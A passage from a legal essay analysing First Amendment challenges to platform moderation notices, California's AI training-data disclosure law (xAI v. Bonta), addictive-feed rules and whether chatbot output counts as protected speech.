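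Neither state had said much about why it wanted these notices. The lawyers assumed in their brief that the states could show an interest in helping users understand how platforms enforce their terms. They were less generous about the must-carry provisions, which they opposed partly because the states had offered no evidence of a specific harm. Some difference is justified, because *Zauderer* requires less of a government than intermediate scrutiny does. But a sliding scale still requires a government interest to weigh, and the lawyers largely supplied that interest themselves.

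### The European comparison

The lawyers' best practical evidence came from the European Union. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove, disable access to, demote or otherwise restrict the visibility of a post. The European Commission provides a standard list of basic reasons, such as "hate speech" or "human trafficking", that platforms can use in their notices. The lawyers pointed out that the platforms already used automated systems to comply and had not told the Court that the European duty chilled their moderation.

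This is good evidence that a platform can send short notices on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about chilling, since a company may change its moderation without mentioning it in an American brief. Europe's rule, like Florida's, has a broader trigger than Texas's because it covers demotion as well as removal. If platforms can comply with the European rule, the number of notices cannot be the whole problem with Florida's law, and the case against that law must rest more on the detail it requires and the damages it allows.

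### Whether explanations expose editors to pressure

NetChoice compared the explanation duties to making a newspaper explain why it rejected each of a million letters to the editor. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and the ACLU, in a brief supporting NetChoice, argued that the laws force platforms to disclose their editorial standards, which are subjective. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has warned that a state can use such duties to pressure platforms over their editorial decisions. Officials enforcing these duties have to ask whether an explanation was honest and complete, which invites them to examine how the platform made its choice.

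Krishnan and her co-authors answered that platforms write their editorial standards into contracts with users and decide what to publish by mechanically applying those terms, whereas newspapers have no such contracts with people who send them letters and do not usually decide what to print that way. They compared the duty Texas placed on platforms to a law requiring a publisher that cancels an author's book to identify the contract clause it relied on.

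That comparison answers the claim that the notices contain opinions well, because a clause number is a fact even if choosing it took a lot of judgment. The comparison does less to answer the worry about pressure. Suppose Texas officials believe that a platform removes conservative posts and cites its harassment rule as a pretext. They could investigate whether the stated reason was the real one, and the platform might leave the next such post up to avoid trouble. The sliding scale can account for this because it weighs chilling effects, but the lawyers' discussion of Texas concentrates on the cost of sending notices. Texas doesn't provide for private damages, which reduces the danger from user lawsuits but doesn't remove the danger from officials.

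### *Moody* and *X Corp. v. Bonta*

In *Moody*, Justice Kagan cited *Zauderer* when she left the lower courts to decide whether the explanation duties unduly burden expression. That part of the opinion, which six justices joined, supports the view that *Zauderer* applies beyond misleading advertising, since moderation notices do not correct any advertisement. But Kagan did not say how much burden is too much or adopt the sliding scale. Justice Thomas wrote separately that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer*. The platforms' objections to Texas's broader reporting duties were not before the Court.

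Later in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took a stricter approach in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. X Corp., which owns X (formerly Twitter), had challenged AB 587, a California law requiring social media companies to report on their moderation policies under categories chosen by the state. The trial court had allowed the law under *Zauderer*. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the appeals panel classified the reports as noncommercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. The panel suggested that a state could still make companies disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies, but California had gone further by requiring them to address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" such as racism and radicalization.

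*X Corp.* leaves room for a notice like Texas's. A platform that cites its own harassment rule is disclosing how it applied an existing policy, while AB 587 made companies organize their reports around the state's list of controversial subjects. But the decision complicates the argument in the Institute's brief. The lawyers focused on whether a disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, and treated it as fairly easy to show from the contract between platform and user that the disclosure is commercial. In the Ninth Circuit, a state may fail to show that the disclosure is commercial before a court even considers the burden it imposes.

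The same court also blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children. It held that the reports were not commercial speech because businesses had to "opine on" the risk of exposure to harmful content. Required warnings can also fail when scientists disagree about the danger. In 2019 the court upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation under *Zauderer*, but later panels cited such disagreement in rejecting cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate. Krishnan and her colleagues had cited the acrylamide case as an example of a warning that took one side of an unresolved debate.

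### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, applies this body of law to generative AI. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build a system, covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

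The duty took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it applies to systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. The statute contains no penalty of its own, but the state can probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the chatbot Grok, sued around the time the law took effect. It challenged the law only as applied to itself, so it avoided the facial question that had defeated NetChoice's cases. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in central California refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length.

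Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. Someone who wants to ask medical questions, for example, may want to know whether a model's training data includes medical data. xAI argued that California was really trying to root out bias and so influence what Grok says. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulates a model's outputs. He therefore did not need to decide whether those outputs are speech.

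He then chose a stricter test than the Institute favors. He might have been "inclined" to find that the law satisfied *Zauderer*, but he thought the Supreme Court had rarely used that case outside misleading advertising. So he applied *Central Hudson*, the intermediate test for commercial speech, under which a law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Oddly, according to his opinion, xAI had argued for *Zauderer* at this stage. His choice is also hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's cell phone decision, which applied *Zauderer* to a safety warning, and with Kagan's use of *Zauderer* in *Moody*.

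Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suppose that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he thought further evidence might show that they had little value or required too much. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win.

### The appeal

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company complained that Bernal had recognized "consumer curiosity" as an insufficient interest, yet had ruled against it by speculating that California might find a better one later. The complaint has some force. *Central Hudson* makes the state justify its law, so a thin record should not automatically count against the company. Under *Zauderer*, as the Institute reads it, California would have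 less to prove.

Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported that the state told the court transparency for the public is "an important governmental interest". The state also argued that the summaries help people compare systems and see where the systems' biases or limitations might come from.

The Knight First Amendment Institute filed its amicus brief supporting California on 22 July 2026. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes the argument that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that "facilitate the free flow of accurate information" about commercial products or services. Under that standard, xAI had not shown a violation, because the law helps inform users and does not appear to place an undue burden on xAI's speech. Krishnan and her colleagues had proposed the same kind of review for moderation notices. She is not among the lawyers listed in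 the Institute's press statement (Stephany Kim, Jake Karr, Xiangnong (George) Wang and Abdo), so the application to AI training data should be credited to the Institute rather than to her.

The extension is reasonable, but one part of the 2023 argument does not apply to training-data summaries. The lawyers had emphasized that Texas's notices concern the terms of service that users accept, whereas a training-data summary describes how a company made its product. The Institute therefore needs the broader reading of *Zauderer*, which covers factual disclosures about products as well as terms.

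AB 2013 looks much less burdensome on the sliding scale than Florida's explanation duty. A developer publishes a summary when it releases or substantially updates a system, rather than answering each user individually, and the statute creates no $100,000 claims. xAI has already posted a disclosure that names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data. Its more serious objection is about trade secrets, since it says rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California responds that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. The outcome may depend on how much detail the state can demand, because the statute's list of twelve topics is not exhaustive.

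When the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest pressed California's lawyer on where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision as of 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his court, and the disclosure duty remains in force.

### What the decision could change

The appeal has attracted attention because xAI's theory would affect much more than training data disclosures. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief supporting California on the same day as the Institute. Its senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, told Transformer in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would influence other transparency laws. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, reports that xAI wants to limit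 *Zauderer* to preventing deceptive advertising or, failing that, to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. LawAI thinks either limit would endanger requirements in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and perhaps ordinary financial disclosures too.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks. These laws may be harder to defend than AB 2013, even if the Institute's view of *Zauderer* prevails. A developer can report when it collected a dataset without offering an opinion, but estimating how likely a model is to cause a disaster takes judgment. Krishnan and her co-authors defended Texas's notices because those notices required no judgment. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's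 framing of a disputed issue.

A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate disclosures, issued shortly before the xAI argument, is consistent with that advice. Business groups had challenged two California laws under the First Amendment, and the US District Court for the Central District of California had left both in place in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the appeals court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, which involve more estimation and prediction. Most of AB 2013's twelve topics are closer to the disclosures the court allowed.

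## Algorithms and AI outputs

Krishnan does not appear to have published a view on whether the First Amendment protects what an AI system writes. Her closest remark, in the 2021 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that Facebook arranges its feed to hold attention and not to convey a message. The 2023 brief does not name engagement-based ranking as an editorial activity. The Institute has since published a blog post, *Of Slop and Swarms*, on whether First Amendment law could borrow from copyright law's approach to machine-produced works.

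### What *Moody* left open

The Supreme Court also did not decide whether ranking is expressive. In a footnote, Justice Kagan said the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without any regard to independent content standards.

Justice Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately about algorithms whose results may not reflect a human decision. She thought that if people at a platform decide to remove posts supporting a certain candidate, the First Amendment protects that choice even if software finds the posts and does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also questioned whether the same protection applies when a platform has an AI tool remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine what is hateful, because then perhaps no person has decided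 which ideas to exclude.

Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, was more skeptical. He observed that even the people who build AI models often don't understand why the models make the decisions they do, and questioned whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones.

EPIC reads the footnote broadly. It takes *Moody* to protect only the enforcement of content guidelines, and argues that personalization evaluates users rather than messages and is therefore "blind to the meaning" of what it selects. Meta reads the footnote narrowly, as excluding only feeds that have no content standards at all. On that reading, the whole Facebook feed is expressive because Facebook's standards apply to it. The words "solely" and "without any regard" favor Meta's reading. But Kagan also described her opinion as explaining why content moderation choices are expressive, which gives EPIC a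 reason to treat the rest of the feed separately.

### California's law on "addictive feeds"

Courts in California have had to consider that footnote in cases about SB 976, a 2024 state law. The law bars platforms from giving a child, without a parent's consent, a feed that selects or ranks other users' posts using information about the child. Children can still search for posts and follow accounts they choose.

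NetChoice challenged the law on behalf of its members, and the Ninth Circuit declined to block the feed provisions on 9 September 2025. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Ryan Nelson wrote for the panel that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions. He wrote that an algorithm that only gives people the content they appear to want "probably is not expressive".

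NetChoice lost because its claims depended on how each algorithm works. It had offered detailed evidence about only YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, so the panel held that the companies would have to bring their own claims about their feeds. The facial challenge failed for a similar reason, since the law might cover thousands of other sites. Nelson wondered about ESPN, chess.com and Airbnb, and called AI "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own".

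The panel did block a rule that hid the number of likes on a post from children. Nelson reasoned that a platform could presumably tell a child that other people had interacted with a post, but not how many had liked it, so the rule depended on what the platform said. He concluded that it failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. This part of the ruling may help people who want the First Amendment to protect AI outputs, since software produces a like count without anyone writing it.

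After the Ninth Circuit denied NetChoice a rehearing, Meta, TikTok and Google pursued their own cases with evidence about their own systems. Judge Edward Davila ruled against all three on 5 August in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Each company first filters out posts that break its rules and then ranks the rest. Meta's models, for example, estimate the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combine the estimates into a single score.

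The companies said their feeds convey a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila disagreed because the companies do not decide what is interesting. A company can show someone cat videos without having any opinion about cats, whereas banning nudity involves a judgment about nudity. He described the feed as "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He did not think it mattered that employees had chosen engagement as the algorithm's goal.

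Davila did not cite Krishnan's essay, but he reached much the same conclusion about ranking. His method is closer to the brief's because he separated two activities within one feed and asked whether each was expressive. EPIC (2026) welcomed the result and described adding engagement-maximizing features as a "content-agnostic" choice.

His reasoning has some weak points. He faulted the feeds for lacking a particular expressive message, but he also quoted *Hurley*, the parade case, for the rule that protection does not require a "narrow, succinctly articulable message". He relied on Alito's opinion, which only three justices supported, for the idea that some compilations are "dumb pipes". The goal a company chooses for its feed can also affect what people read, even if nobody there picks the posts. A feed that rewards comments may show more arguments than one designed for long-term satisfaction,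 which is how YouTube describes its own.

Davila also rejected the argument that the law violates children's right to receive information, reasoning that they can search for anything the feed would have shown them. Calvert (2026) objected in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* that the ruling makes it harder for minors to view lawful content efficiently. The litigation had mostly been about the companies' rights, as Mackey (2026) explains in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, but EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Wikimedia Foundation have put users' rights at the center of their brief in the appeal. The users' argument has some force, because a teenager can only search for something she already knows to look for. But the law doesn't remove any post, and a parent can restore the feed.

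Davila said that more evidence could change the outcome. He later refused to block the law during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reported that the state filed its arguments with the Ninth Circuit in October.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Unlike a feed, which arranges posts that people have written, a chatbot produces new text. The first prominent ruling on whether that text is speech came in a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. He had become attached to a character inspired by *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, and Google, which she said had helped develop it. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot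 Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the suit alleged that a chatbot used sexually suggestive language and asked whether "he had a plan" for suicide.

The companies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Garcia replied that output is speech only if it reflects a person's intent to communicate. She cited an appeals court decision about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners claimed free speech rights for him. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case* reports that Character Technologies called the comparison misplaced.

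In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. WUFT (2025) reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage". She found Barrett's concurrence instructive on whether the output was expressive and said the companies had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. Yet she also allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". This is awkward, because a right to receive speech is of little use if the output turns out not to be speech.

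Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. *The Listener's First Amendment* emphasizes that her refusal to decide reflected the early stage of the case. She allowed claims about defective design and failure to warn, treating Character.AI as a product for those claims. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory". The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

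No court appears to have settled the question by early December 2026, and Judge Bernal did not need to decide it in *xAI v. Bonta*. It will probably come up again soon, since the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a tracker listing nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. The answer could greatly affect those cases. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its guidebook, partly because it feared that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. Developers would like the same protection when a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

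### Whether anyone is speaking

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that when an AI system produces text, no one with First Amendment rights is communicating. The system has no constitutional rights. Its developer designed it to produce almost anything, including statements that nobody at the company has thought of, and a user who asks a question does not write the answer. A safety law that stops models from helping with bioterrorism or cyberattacks has to limit what they output, and Salib worries that courts might strike it down if they considered every output protected speech.

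Other scholars reach the same conclusion for different reasons, which Lawfare compares. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that the models lack any intent to communicate. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that speakers must know what they are saying when they say it, and that no person knows what a model will produce. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights*, Austin and Levy would deny protection to every output of a system trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. That seems too broad, because platforms use machine learning to find posts that break their rules, and the Supreme Court in *Moody* treated enforcing those rules as expressive.

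On the other side, TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) rejects Conway's ruling as contrary to "law and logic". Corbin Barthold of NetChoice gave three arguments for protection at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September. He argued first that listeners have their own rights, so Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. His second argument was that people use chatbots as tools for speech, and a state cannot avoid the First Amendment by taxing a newspaper's ink and paper. Third, he argued that the companies have rights of their own, because developers express themselves when they decide whether a model has a sense of humor and how strongly it disagrees with users.

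Kate Ruane of CDT agreed that the most important rights belong to users, and added that the First Amendment has never been absolute. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that AI itself has no free speech rights, but that restrictions on it can violate the rights of people who speak through it or want to read what it produces.

The argument from listeners is the best answer to Salib because it does not require a speaker with rights. Still, Aristotle meant what he wrote, so his readers' rights do not prove that people have an equal right to text that nobody meant. As for the companies' argument, a developer may make an expressive choice when it gives a model a sense of humor, but that does not mean the developer is speaking in every answer the model gives.

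Megan Iorio of EPIC took a middle position on the same panel. She said that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not, and that the hard part is telling them apart. Her approach is closest to the one in the brief Krishnan signed.

### The brief's test applied to AI

Under the brief's test, a court would look at the specific activity a law regulates, without having to decide whether AI outputs in general are speech. Krishnan has not applied the brief or her essay to chatbots, so the following answers are inferences, not her views.

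Suppose a developer has a written policy that its model will not produce propaganda for terrorist groups, and a state bans refusals based on a request's viewpoint. Enforcing the policy looks editorial under the brief's test because, like enforcing community standards, it carries out a judgment by people at the company that certain content is not worth producing. Davila found platforms' written standards expressive for much the same reason. A policy that told the model to refuse anything "harmful" and left the interpretation to the model would be harder to defend, because Barrett's doubts about "hateful" content would apply.

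The 2021 essay's reasoning would probably protect fewer refusals. When a chatbot declines to write something and explains why, the refusal may fit the exception Krishnan made for warning labels, since users would probably see it as the company's own view. The exception probably doesn't cover a chatbot that quietly leaves out an argument, because users may not realize that the company has made a choice.

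A state might forbid developers to train companion chatbots to maximize the time children spend with them. If the reasoning about feeds also applies to chatbots, choosing engagement as a goal is not editorial, and the First Amendment may not apply. But SB 976 leaves every post available to a child who searches for it, whereas a different training goal changes the words a chatbot writes. A court could therefore find that the chatbot law burdens expression. It would probably apply intermediate scrutiny if the law covered all subjects and viewpoints equally. The state would then need evidence that this kind of training harms children, just as, according to the brief, Florida and Texas needed evidence. A law that prohibited a chatbot from discussing suicide or declaring its love would be content-based, and much harder to defend if the replies are speech.

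Krishnan's essay points more clearly toward allowing the ban on training for engagement, because its point about feeds designed to capture attention applies to companion chatbots too. However, television producers and tabloid editors also want to hold people's attention, and they don't lose First Amendment protection for that reason. Her point about attribution is harder to apply. Users know that their friends wrote the posts in a feed, but no person wrote the chatbot's reply, so they might attribute it to the company, the fictional character or nobody.

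Finally, a law requiring every model to give the state's preferred view of immigration would very likely be unconstitutional under the brief's test. A developer that has decided how its model should discuss politics has exercised editorial judgment, and under *Moody* a state may not change private speech to correct the balance of views. The law would be objectionable even if nobody had chosen the model's political slant, because the four lawyers wanted to protect editorial judgment partly to keep government from distorting public debate. Users could also assert their own right to receive answers that the state has not dictated. Iorio said that official control over the viewpoints people see is probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area.

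The developer's defense is less certain under the essay's test. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject may have no more overall message than Facebook's News Feed. Krishnan did not suggest that a state could dictate political views, but a developer relying on her test would have to show that its model's answers are more like newspaper articles than a feed of other people's posts. It could reasonably argue that they are, since it built the system that generated them.
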